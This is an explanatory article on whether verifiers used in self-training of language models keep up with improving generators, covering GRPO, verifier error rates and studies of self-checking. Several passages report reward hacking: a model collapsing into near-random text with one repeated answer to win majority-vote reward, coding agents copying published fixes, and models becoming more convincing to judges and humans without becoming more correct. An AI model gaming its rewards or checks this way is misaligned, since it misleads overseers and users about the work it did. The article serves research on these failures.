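# Whether verifiers can keep up with improving generators, and what adversarial tests add to self-training

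## How a model trains on answers that a verifier accepts

Self-training means training an AI model on its own outputs to improve it. The model, or generator, produces many answers, pieces of code or mathematical proofs. A verifier scores them, and training then makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. The verifier can be a program that compares an answer with a key, a suite of software tests, a proof checker, a second model or a person. All of these only estimate whether an output is correct, and the estimate differs from the ground truth, meaning whether the output really is correct, more often than one might guess.

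Training on verified answers is attractive because nobody has to write out solutions. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, argued that human examples cap the performance of a model that copies them, whereas a model that finds its own solutions needs only a check on the result. But the model then learns from whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers.

### One round of self-training

A language model picks each word partly at random, so eight attempts at one mathematics problem will usually give eight different solutions, with several different final answers. The verifier scores each solution, and an update adjusts the model's parameters to make the high-scoring ones more likely. The adjusted model then generates new answers, and the process repeats for thousands of rounds.

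Versions of the loop differ mainly in how they update the model. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) mostly study rejection sampling, which discards every answer below a threshold score and fine-tunes the model on the rest, much as if people had written them. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also uses the low scores. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced that name for training in which an answer earns a fixed reward if a program confirms that it is correct, and zero otherwise. DeepSeek-AI trained its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way, using 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

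That run used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older algorithm PPO needs a second network, the critic, to estimate how well an answer ought to score. GRPO drops the critic and compares each answer with the average of its own group. The result is the answer's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

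Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and $G$ is the number of answers in the group. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, and an advantage further from zero has a stronger effect.

Suppose the verifier accepts 3 answers out of 8. The rewards are three 1s and five 0s, so the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{3 \times 5}/8 \approx 0.484$. Each accepted answer gets $(1 - 0.375)/0.484 \approx +1.29$, and each rejected answer gets $(0 - 0.375)/0.484 \approx -0.77$. These values depend only on the verifier's decisions, so a wrong answer that it accepted still gets +1.29, and the update still makes a correct answer that it rejected less likely.

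For accept-or-reject rewards, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that the update from one group of answers is the difference between its accepted and rejected answers, scaled by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The scale is 0.5 when a group of eight splits evenly and 0.33 when only one answer passes. When the verifier accepts or rejects all eight, the scale is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. From recorded solve rates for 215,608 problems, Bay and Yearick calculated that this would happen in 44% of groups of eight.

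Selective pressure is the degree to which the reward still separates better outputs from worse ones. There is none when every answer in a group gets the same score. Sometimes that is harmless, because the generator has mastered the problem. But *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that a group with equal scores provides no training signal, however many of its answers are wrong. If a lax verifier passes eight answers, three of them wrong, the group provides no signal, just as if all eight were correct.

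### What each kind of verifier can miss

The simplest verifier compares the final answer with a key. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used programs of this type on mathematics problems. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct, but the programs rejected about 14% of correct answers because hand-written rules do not always match equivalent forms, such as 0.5π and 90° or 3 hours and 180 minutes.

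A matching answer also does not show that the reasoning behind it is sound. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives the example of a solution that sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and on the next line writes x = 73, which is correct. How much this matters is less clear. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 solutions that had a correct final answer and an error somewhere in the reasoning, and the argument for the answer failed in only two. The other errors were in abandoned attempts and side remarks, or were slips that did not affect the result. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures, but does not test, that training could make the problem worse, since a reward for matching the key is the same for guess-and-check as for a derivation.

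The usual verifier for code is a test suite, a limited set of inputs paired with the outputs that a correct program should give. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of software repair tasks from GitHub in which hidden tests decide the reward. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a test that rejects some correct fix, for instance by calling a private function that the bug report never mentions. On a cleaned set of tasks, 26.1% of the 1,854 distinct patches that passed the tests were wrong. One patch, for the data library pandas, satisfied every test but ignored an option the user had set.

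That 26.1% could be too low or too high. The audit counted a patch as wrong only if two AI models called it incorrect and a running counterexample confirmed it, and it left another 37.3% of patches undetermined. But when two of the researchers checked by hand 15 of the patches counted as wrong, one judged 10 of them incorrect and the other 12. Whatever their exact number, such errors are awkward for training because they are not random. A test suite with a hole accepts the same wrong program every time it appears, as Zhang (2026) observes in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*.

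Formal proof checkers such as Lean come closest to certainty, because they check every step of a proof mechanically. But they cannot check that the formal statement means what its author intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A correct formal version says that there is some point x where the function's value is at least as high as at every other point y. If the order is swapped, so that for every y there is some such x, the statement becomes trivial, because x can be y itself. A generator could prove it in one line and be rewarded. If the formal version leaves out the requirement that the set is non-empty, the statement is false, so no generator can be rewarded for proving it. Much mathematics also never reaches a proof checker, and Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) note in *Shrinking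 the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* that Lean cannot process every proof.

A language model acting as judge can score nearly anything, including web pages and essays, but it is the easiest kind of verifier to fool. Huang and colleagues got judges that write out their reasoning to accept answers made of empty characters or garbled text, though judges that output only a verdict were harder to fool. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a model trained against such judges got more of its wrong answers accepted, but its true accuracy did not change. DeepSeek-AI chose not to use learned reward models for mathematics and code because they can be fooled.

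The remaining option is human review, which is slow. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* that AI can produce candidate solutions to research problems faster than experts can read them. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, rates expert review as faithful to what the user wants and hard to game, with cost as its only weakness. That rating seems generous for human reviewers in general. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), reinforcement learning from human feedback raised the error rate of people judging a model's programs from 31.3% to 45.7%.

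### Measuring the verifier

Comparing verifiers requires a sample of answers known to be correct or incorrect from a more reliable source, such as a slow expert check. Here is an invented sample of 200 answers.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 90 | 120 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, 72/80 = 0.90. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, 30/120 = 0.25. The error detection rate (TNR) is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, 90/120 = 0.75, which is always 1 − FPR. Which rate matters most depends on the task. Nie and colleagues maximise TNR under a limit on how many valid solutions the verifier rejects, because an expert has to spend time on every wrong candidate it accepts.

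Youden's J combines the rates into one number, J = TPR − FPR, here 0.65. A perfect verifier has J = 1. A verifier that accepts 60% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones has J = 0 and does no better than chance. If J is negative, the verifier accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive in *Rate or Fate?* that training with a noisy verifier raises accuracy when J is positive and lowers it when J is negative.

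J describes the verifier's errors. A trainer also wants to know how much the verifier's choices can improve accuracy, which requires grouping the answers by problem. Suppose the 200 answers are eight attempts at each of 25 problems. Of the 200 answers, 80 (40%) are correct, and 22 of the problems (88%) have at least one correct attempt. The verifier picks one answer per problem, and its pick is correct for 17 problems (68%).

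The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the verifier's picks minus the accuracy of an average answer, which here is 68 − 40 = 28 points. A model that learned to match the verifier's picks would go from 40% to 68%. According to Song and colleagues, the model improves in one round by at least the gap, minus whatever the update loses by imitating the selected answers imperfectly. They also show that the gap is positive whenever the weight the verifier gives an answer correlates positively with its correctness on every problem.

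The selection shortfall is how often the samples include a correct answer minus how often the verifier picks one, or 88 − 68 = 20 points. For five problems, the generator produced a correct answer but the verifier did not pick it.

The gap and the shortfall add up to 48 points (88 − 40), a total that depends only on the generator's samples. For a fixed set of answers, a better verifier therefore raises the gap and lowers the shortfall by the same amount. A perfect verifier would have a gap of 48 and a shortfall of 0, while picking at random would on average give a gap of 0 and a shortfall of 48. The two are easy to confuse when reading the literature, because Saad-Falcon and colleagues call the shortfall the "generation-verification gap" and try to shrink it, while Song and colleagues want their gap to be large.

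### What changes when the generator improves

Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the verifier instead of doing the task. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes the symptom as a rise in the training reward while the model's performance on the real objective falls.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model without an answer key. The model answered each problem 32 times, and each answer that matched the most common one earned a reward. Majority answers are right more often than average answers, so the gap was positive at first, and early in training the model improved about as fast as one trained on the true answers. When it trained on a set of competition problems, its accuracy on separate tests peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed while the reward rose sharply. The model had started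 to write near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Identical answers all match the majority, so this earned the maximum reward, and once all 32 answers to each problem were the same, the reward gave the model no signal to change.

Every hacked answer is a false positive, but *The Verification Horizon* distinguishes hacking from ordinary false positives. A test suite that checks too little will accept some wrong programs whatever the generator does. A coding agent that looks up the published fix on the internet avoids solving the task, and how often this happens depends on the agent. This is one reason TPR and FPR depend on the generator as well as the verifier, and can change as the generator is trained.

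A verifier with a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.25 on a weak model's blunders may accept a larger share of a stronger model's errors. Song and colleagues give the example of a generator that is already right 99% of the time. It can improve by at most one percentage point, and its remaining mistakes are likely to be so subtle that only a very strong verifier would catch them. But a proof checker applies the same rules to every proof, however clever, so the effect of a better generator probably depends on the kind of verifier.

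Where the verifier does get worse, the question is whether people or models can improve it, or its tests, fast enough to keep up. The Qwen Team holds that no fixed reward stays reliable as the generator keeps improving, so the verifier has to change too. In one repair, aimed at shortcuts it had already found, the team added a judge of task quality and a monitor for suspicious behaviour. The share of tasks that its coding agent solved by hacking then fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share that it solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

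## Whether verification gets harder as the generator improves

Self-training can work because models often recognise good answers more reliably than they produce them. But checking can get harder as the answers improve, even if it remains easier than producing them.

### Is checking easier than solving?

Finding the prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The difference becomes enormous for numbers with hundreds of digits. Problems like this belong to the class NP, which means a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, whether or not anyone knows a quick way to find one. Large Sudoku grids and many scheduling problems are also in NP. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds the example of convex optimisation, where a certificate can prove that a proposed solution is the best one.

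John Wentworth (2022) argued against generalising from such cases in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post on the forum LessWrong. His counterexample is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program eventually stops. Writing a program that stops is trivial, since one that prints a word and exits will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve the halting problem for every program, so no checker can handle every program that someone might submit.

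A reply in the post's comment thread pointed out that a cooperative author can write programs that are easy to check. If every loop in a program repeats a fixed number of times, a reader can see that the program stops. The difficulty comes mainly from adversaries. An adversary could submit a program that searches for a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture and stops only if it finds one, so the checker would have to settle the conjecture to know whether the program stops.

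A generator trained by reinforcement learning is somewhere between a cooperative author and an adversary. Training does not require any intent to deceive, but it rewards whatever the verifier accepts, and an ordinary accept-or-reject reward gives no extra credit for work that is easy to check.

Complexity theory also assumes a checker that follows its procedure without mistakes. Multiplying 83 by 97 or running a formal proof checker gives the same result whoever proposed the answer, but a language model has to carry out the check itself and may get it wrong. Song and colleagues tested this with 288 Sudoku puzzles on a 4-by-4 grid, where checking means looking for repeated digits in rows, columns and quadrants. Only the largest models improved much by checking their own solutions. Qwen-2 72B, Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter model, was right in 8.8% of its attempts, and selecting among them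 raised its accuracy by 17.0 percentage points. The 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing.

### One verifier, many generators

To measure how much a verifier's error rates depend on which model wrote the answers, Zhou and colleagues had 15 models both solve problems and verify solutions. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each model attempted 4,444 problems 64 times each. The problems came from 12 benchmarks covering mathematics, academic knowledge and reasoning about short texts. The verifiers then read a problem and one solution without the answer key, wrote an assessment, and finally judged the solution correct or incorrect.

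Zhou and colleagues measured error detection only on problems that every generator had answered incorrectly at least once. A strong generator makes most of its mistakes on hard problems, while a weak one makes them on problems of every difficulty, so a simple comparison of detection rates would have been misleading. They drew one wrong answer per problem from each generator, repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results. They used the same method to measure how often verifiers accept correct answers, on problems that every generator had solved at least once.

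In mathematics, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. In most pairings of verifier and generator, the verifier accepted more than 70% of correct answers, and this rate approached 100% for the strongest generators. Error detection fell with stronger generators in all three subject areas and for nearly every verifier. The drop persisted when Zhou and colleagues reworded the instructions, used verifiers that reason at length before judging, and repeated the mathematics tests with a 235-billion-parameter model.

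Suppose that both generators are right half the time and that the verifier accepts 95% of correct answers from either. Out of 200 answers from the weak generator, it accepts 95 correct ones and 32 wrong ones, so 75% of the accepted answers are correct. Out of 200 answers from the strong generator, it accepts 95 correct ones and 83 wrong ones, so only 53% of the accepted answers are correct. The generation-verification gap drops from 25 points to 3, and Youden's J from 0.63 to 0.12.

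Mistakes in the answer keys could explain part of the fall. If a key is wrong, every generator is likely to have given "wrong" answers to that problem, so the problem tends to pass the filter. If a strong generator's answer is in fact right, a verifier that accepts it appears to have missed an error. But such mistakes would have to be extremely common to explain the whole fall. If the verifier caught 68% of real errors from both generators and accepted every correct answer, three quarters of Qwen3-32B's supposed errors would have to be correct answers.

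Song and colleagues had already found something similar when they paired generators and verifiers of different sizes from the older Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. The gap grew with the verifier's pretraining compute (the amount of calculation used in its initial training) when the generator was fixed, and shrank as the generator's compute grew when the verifier was fixed. They attributed the shrinking to errors that are harder to detect, but the gap would shrink even if errors were equally easy to detect, because a better generator leaves less room for improvement. For example, a verifier that accepts 95% of correct answers and 32% of wrong ones raises an accuracy of 50% by 25 points, but an accuracy of 90% by only 6. Zhou and colleagues measured error detection directly, on the same problems for every generator, so their result is better evidence that errors become harder to detect.

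### Why strong generators' errors are harder to see

Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall to the kind of mistake each generator makes. One of their problems asks for the probability that two people, each picking at random from the first six primes, get an even sum. Llama-3.1-8B correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but later counted that case among the even sums and concluded that the probability was 100%. The verifier rejected this self-contradictory solution. A stronger model more often makes one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasons consistently from there.

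In a larger test of this explanation, GPT-4.1-mini checked 98,782 wrong solutions for surface errors: self-contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or mathematical facts, and missing final answers. These errors became rarer as the generators improved. GPT-4.1-mini could have overlooked more of them in polished solutions, which would exaggerate the trend, but a missing final answer is much easier to notice than a wrong one.

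On harder problems, verifiers accepted fewer correct answers, but their error detection showed no consistent trend. The drop seems to occur because verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare results. When GPT-4o checked a correct answer of 1/3 to a probability puzzle, it calculated 1/5 and rejected the solution. On hard problems, 39.1% of its wrongful rejections involved a solving mistake of this kind. Someone who moves a generator on to harder problems as it improves should therefore expect the verifier to accept more wrong answers because the generator is stronger, and to reject more correct ones because the problems are harder.

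Models that solve more problems are also better verifiers on average, so one remedy is to use a stronger model as the verifier. The relation between solving and verifying is nearly linear on problems of medium difficulty but flattens on hard ones. In one group of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet the average of the true positive and error detection rates was about 0.7 for each model. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B solved nearly everything, but their verification scores differed by about 0.1. A model that can solve a problem may therefore still miss a subtle flaw in another model's solution.

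Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as filters for other models' answers. The stronger the generator, the smaller GPT-4o's advantage. With a strong generator, filtering added at most about 10 points of accuracy, whichever verifier was used. Lack of room for improvement does not explain this, because the researchers measured difficulty separately for each generator. Problems that a strong model solves half the time were compared with problems that a weak model solves half the time. On the text-reasoning problems, the smaller verifier caught more of the strongest generator's errors than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o was still slightly ahead overall because it accepted more correct answers.

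Using GPT-4o as the verifier instead of a 7-billion-parameter model did little to restore error detection. The comparison doesn't show how well a verifier clearly stronger than every generator in the study would do. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and far more capable models now exist.

The same pattern makes weak generators more useful than their raw accuracy suggests. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B, a small model from Google, scored 10.3 points lower than the larger Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap was 2.5 points.

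### When a model checks its own answers

In self-checking the generator and the verifier are the same model, so any improvement changes both. Song and colleagues found a trend here that looks like the opposite of their result for fixed verifiers. They defined the relative gap, which divides the gap on each problem by the room left for improvement and averages the result over all problems:

$$\text{relative gap} = \text{average over problems of } \frac{\text{accuracy after selection} - \text{accuracy before}}{1 - \text{accuracy before}}$$

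With some verification methods, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. The figures below are for the Qwen-2 family on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Each model scored its own answers from 1 to 10, and Song and colleagues kept those that scored at least 8.

| Model | Accuracy before selection | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26.2% | 0.6 | 1.6% |
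| Qwen-2 1.5B | 48.8% | 2.8 | 10.0% |
| Qwen-2 7B | 76.4% | 2.0 | 13.7% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81.7% | 2.1 | 14.3% |

From the 1.5B model upwards, the relative gap grows although the absolute gap does not. The larger models gain about 2 points instead of 2.8, but this is a larger share of their errors because they make far fewer.

This is compatible with the results for fixed verifiers. When only the generator improves, the same verifier has to catch subtler errors. When a larger model checks its own work, the verifier improves too, and the relative gap also adjusts for the shrinking number of errors. In these base models, which had only pretraining, the verifier's improvement more than offset the difficulty of catching subtler errors.

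The trend is less dependable in models with further training. Among the chat versions that Song and colleagues tested, Llama-2 showed it, but with only three models, and Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2.5 did not. The gap also depends on how the models check answers. When they labelled each answer correct or incorrect without writing out any reasoning, the gap was negative even for some medium-sized models under some thresholds.

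In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain tested newer models on 86 problems from the AIME competition. GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight solutions to each problem and then picked one. At least one of the eight was correct for 54.7% of the problems, and the model picked a correct one for 41.9%. It therefore picked a wrong solution on 11 problems where it had written a correct one, a shortfall of 12.8 percentage points.

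The gap takes one more step. Jain reports that GPT-5.4-mini recovered 36% of its "sampling headroom". If that means the distance from the accuracy $a$ of an average answer to the 54.7% that perfect selection would reach, then

$$\frac{41.9 - a}{54.7 - a} = 0.36, \quad \text{so } a \approx 34.7.$$

The generation-verification gap is then 41.9 − 34.7 = 7.2 points. The gap and the shortfall add up to the 20 points that a perfect verifier would have gained, so self-checking captured little more than a third of the possible gain.

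Jain also concludes that the shortfall widens as models get better at generating, but bases this on two models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-flash. A wider shortfall does not necessarily mean worse checking. For example, a model with 20 points of headroom that recovers 36% of it would have a shortfall of 12.8 points. A model with 40 points of headroom that recovers 43%, the share Jain reports for Gemini, would have a shortfall of 22.8 points even though it selects better.

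The sample is also small. With 86 problems, the true shortfall of GPT-5.4-mini could be between about 6 and 20 points, by the usual approximation. Compared with self-selection, an outside verifier stronger than the generator raised accuracy by 3.5 points, or three problems, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points, or two problems. Even if the stronger verifier and self-selection differed in correctness on only those three problems, all three differences would favor the same method by chance one time in four. Jain's conclusion that an outside verifier helps only if it is at least as capable as the generator may be right, but these differences are too small to establish it.

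### Models that share each other's mistakes

In a much larger study of self-checking, *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. They measured verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the generator's accuracy. This is the improvement to expect if the generator kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer. Across 144 pairs of models, verifier gain predicted actual resampling results well, and the prediction improved as the number of attempts rose from three to ten.

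Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from a verifier in the same family, and most from a verifier in a different family. False positive rates help explain why. Among 21 post-trained models (those trained further after pretraining), better problem-solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. As a model improves at solving problems, it can therefore become more reliable at checking other families' answers while becoming less reliable at checking its own.

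Lu and colleagues then measured how similar the models' solutions were, using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The more a generator's solutions resembled the verifier's own, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. This is a problem for the purest form of self-training, where the generator and the verifier are as similar as two models can be.

Zhou and colleagues found that one verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 68% of errors by a Llama model but 17% of errors by a newer Qwen model. The Qwen generator was both stronger than the Llama model and more similar to the verifier, so some of the drop may come from that similarity. Similarity cannot explain all of it, because error detection also fell with verifiers from other developers.

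The small gains from self-checking seem to conflict with the growing relative gaps that Song and colleagues found. Lu and colleagues point out that the earlier study used older models. They also found that the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families gained more from self-checking than Qwen3 and DeepSeek did. They suggest that newer reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves less for a separate check to find. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of the older families'.

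However, counting phrases does not show that the checks did anything. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found most such checks have little effect on the final answer. The phrases could also be a by-product of training that makes a model favour its own way of reasoning. That preference would raise false positives even if the model did no useful checking during the solution.

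### Mathematics, puzzles and facts

The benefit of checking also depends on the subject. Lu and colleagues found the largest gains on mathematics problems, Sudoku and 3SAT, a logic puzzle that asks for true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions. Gains were smaller on matrix multiplication and on questions that need general or specialist knowledge. A matrix product can be checked by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random vector and comparing the results, which takes far less work than repeating the multiplication. Lu and colleagues attribute the matrix result to the lack of a shortcut for checking, but the models may not have used this one.

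Zhou and colleagues describe how a verifier can do worse than chance on hard multiple-choice questions with three options. A verifier that always gets the wrong answer, and accepts only solutions that match it, rejects every correct solution. It also accepts a wrong solution whenever the generator chose the same wrong option, which happens about half the time. Its true positive rate is then 0 and its error detection rate 0.5, so J is −0.5. Zhou and colleagues did not see this effect in open-ended mathematics, where two models rarely reach the same wrong answer by accident.

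For factual recall, checking may add nothing. Song and colleagues had Qwen-2 models answer 3,610 trivia questions and then judge their own answers. Accuracy rose with model size, reaching 41.5% for the largest, but self-checking added less than 1 point for every model. They reason that if a model did not learn a fact in training, checking its answer cannot supply that fact.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on sentences stating 150 invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. In every family, the models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. Guessing earns 50% on the yes-or-no questions that test recognition and almost nothing on the open questions that test production, so the two scores are not directly comparable. But recognition could be well above chance while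 production was still close to zero. With enough training, the gap usually closed as the models mastered both.

Tests of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024 showed the same sequence. The models could neither recall nor recognise the answer for thinly documented facts, could only recognise it for better-documented ones, and could do both for the best-documented ones.

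The results probably differ because the two studies used different tests. Davidson and colleagues showed the model a correct answer and asked whether it was true. Song and colleagues had the model choose among its own answers, so being able to recognise a correct answer didn't help if the model had never produced one. The wrong answers were also the model's own, which presumably makes them harder to reject than errors from elsewhere.

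The gap that Davidson and colleagues observed shrinks as generation improves, but this is harmless because few errors are left to catch on well-learned facts. The fall that Zhou and colleagues measured is more worrying for self-training because they looked only at wrong answers.

### Training the generator and training the verifier

Most of these experiments compare finished models. No generator in the study by Zhou and colleagues had trained against the verifiers that judged it. In self-training, the generator learns from the verifier's verdicts, so error detection could fall faster than these comparisons suggest. But a verifier that trains alongside the generator could keep detecting errors better than a fixed one.

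Song and colleagues followed Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters through several rounds of self-training. In each round, each model judged its own answers to GSM8K problems and was then trained on the ones it accepted. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for large and small models. The 7-billion-parameter model's answers also became less varied. It became more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts, but less likely to solve it within many.

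The experiment was repeated on the 7-billion-parameter model with different verifiers. When answers were kept only if they matched the answer key, the loss of variety disappeared. When the fixed 72-billion-parameter model was the verifier, the loss remained, because on some questions the generator converged on wrong answers that the larger model accepted. The number of rounds therefore did not cause the loss by itself, and using a verifier much larger than the generator was not enough to prevent it.

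Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after post-training, which for these families includes reinforcement learning with GRPO. Problem-solving accuracy rose by an average of 8.2 points in the Qwen2.5 family and 35.4 points in the Qwen3 family. The trained models also accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from checking their own work, but they became more useful as verifiers of other model families.

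Chen and colleagues tested more directly whether learning to generate also teaches a model to verify. They trained three Qwen2.5 models for 1,000 steps in two separate ways. In generation training, a model earned reward for solving mathematics problems. In verification training, it earned reward only for correctly judging its own current answers, with an answer key determining which were correct. Each training batch had as many correct answers as wrong ones, so a model could not do well by always giving the same verdict. They then had all the models judge solutions from another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

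| Model | Verdicts correct before training | After generation training | After verification training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a model does not get better at verifying its own answers as it gets better at generating them. This fits their results for the two smaller models. After generation training, one model's verdicts hardly changed and the other's got worse. It fits the 7B model poorly, since generation training improved its verdicts almost as much as verification training did. The test also had the models judge another model's answers instead of their own, and Lu and colleagues found that a model can get better at judging another model's answers while getting worse at judging its own. Chen and colleagues did track the 1.5B model's verdicts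 on its own answers during generation training, and these did not improve.

A similar split between generation and verification appears with facts. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version and continued training, the models switched to generating the new answer. When asked to verify answers, they accepted the new one but still accepted the old one too. The training text included no statement that the old answer was now wrong.

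Across six mathematics benchmarks, models trained only to verify solutions solved about as many problems as models trained to generate them: 21.7% against 20.2% for the smallest model, 29.5% against 28.5% for the middle one, and 38.4% against 38.9% for the largest. The largest verification-trained model also used only about a quarter as much text per solution as its generation-trained counterpart. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model which can tell when its solution is going wrong makes fewer pointless checks.

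The 17% detection rate in the study by Zhou and colleagues comes from a general-purpose model that wasn't trained on Qwen3-32B's errors, so it may understate what a retrained verifier could catch. But Chen and colleagues trained their verifiers using an answer key that identified the wrong solutions. None of these experiments retrained a verifier over many rounds against an improving generator without such a key, and none covered software tests.

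## How a verifier's mistakes steer training

A verifier that misses most of a strong generator's errors can still improve the generator if it accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. Rad and colleagues derived a formula for how fast accuracy then rises, assuming that the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. Under that assumption, even poor verifiers look fairly safe. But a generator that learns which wrong answers the verifier accepts may stop improving or even lose ability it already had.

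### The direction and speed of learning

Rad and colleagues worked out how training with GRPO changes $p$, the probability that the model answers a given problem wrongly. GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group.

The verifier accepts a correct answer with probability TPR and a wrong one with probability FPR. The share of all answers that it accepts is therefore

$$q = (1-p)\,\text{TPR} + p\,\text{FPR} = \text{TPR} - Jp,$$

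where $J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$ is Youden's J. Every reward is 0 or 1, so the standard deviation of the rewards is $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$.

GRPO computes an answer's advantage by subtracting $q$ from its reward and dividing by $\sigma$. The average advantage is $(\text{TPR}-q)/\sigma$ for a correct answer and $(\text{FPR}-q)/\sigma$ for a wrong one, a difference of $J/\sigma$.

The next step is to get from advantages to the model's behaviour. Write $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is a number that training can push up or down, and a higher $z$ means more wrong answers. Each sampled answer pushes $z$ by its advantage times the effect of $z$ on the logarithm of that answer's probability. This effect is $1-p$ for a wrong answer and $-p$ for a correct one. Wrong answers turn up with probability $p$ and correct ones with probability $1-p$, so the average push is

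$$p(1-p)\,\frac{\text{FPR}-q}{\sigma} \;-\; (1-p)\,p\,\frac{\text{TPR}-q}{\sigma} \;=\; -\,p(1-p)\,\frac{J}{\sigma}.$$

A small change in $z$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. Multiplying by this factor and by the learning rate $\eta$ gives the rate at which $p$ changes:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\,\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

The learning rate, the standard deviation and the squared terms are all positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction of training. If $J$ is above 0, wrong answers become rarer and the model learns. If $J$ is 0, only random drift remains. If $J$ is below 0, wrong answers come to dominate and accuracy collapses. Many training runs also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. Rad and colleagues show that this penalty stops a collapse before accuracy reaches zero, but it can't make a misleading verifier useful.

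The factor $p^2(1-p)^2$ means that a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, because there is no correct answer to reinforce. It also learns slowly from problems it rarely solves. With a perfect verifier, it learns about 4.6 times more slowly from a problem it solves 10% of the time than from one it solves half the time.

Rad and colleagues conclude that as long as $J$ is positive, a noisy verifier slows learning but does not change the final outcome. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on 10,239 Python programming problems. They treated each problem's test results as the truth, then flipped verdicts at random to set the TPR and FPR. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps, with groups of eight answers. The table gives accuracy on 594 other problems, where the model scored about 12.8% before this training.

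| J | TPR | FPR | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.16% |

Accuracy rose when $J$ was positive, barely moved when it was 0, and collapsed when it was negative. The runs were too short to show whether noisy and perfect verifiers lead to the same final accuracy.

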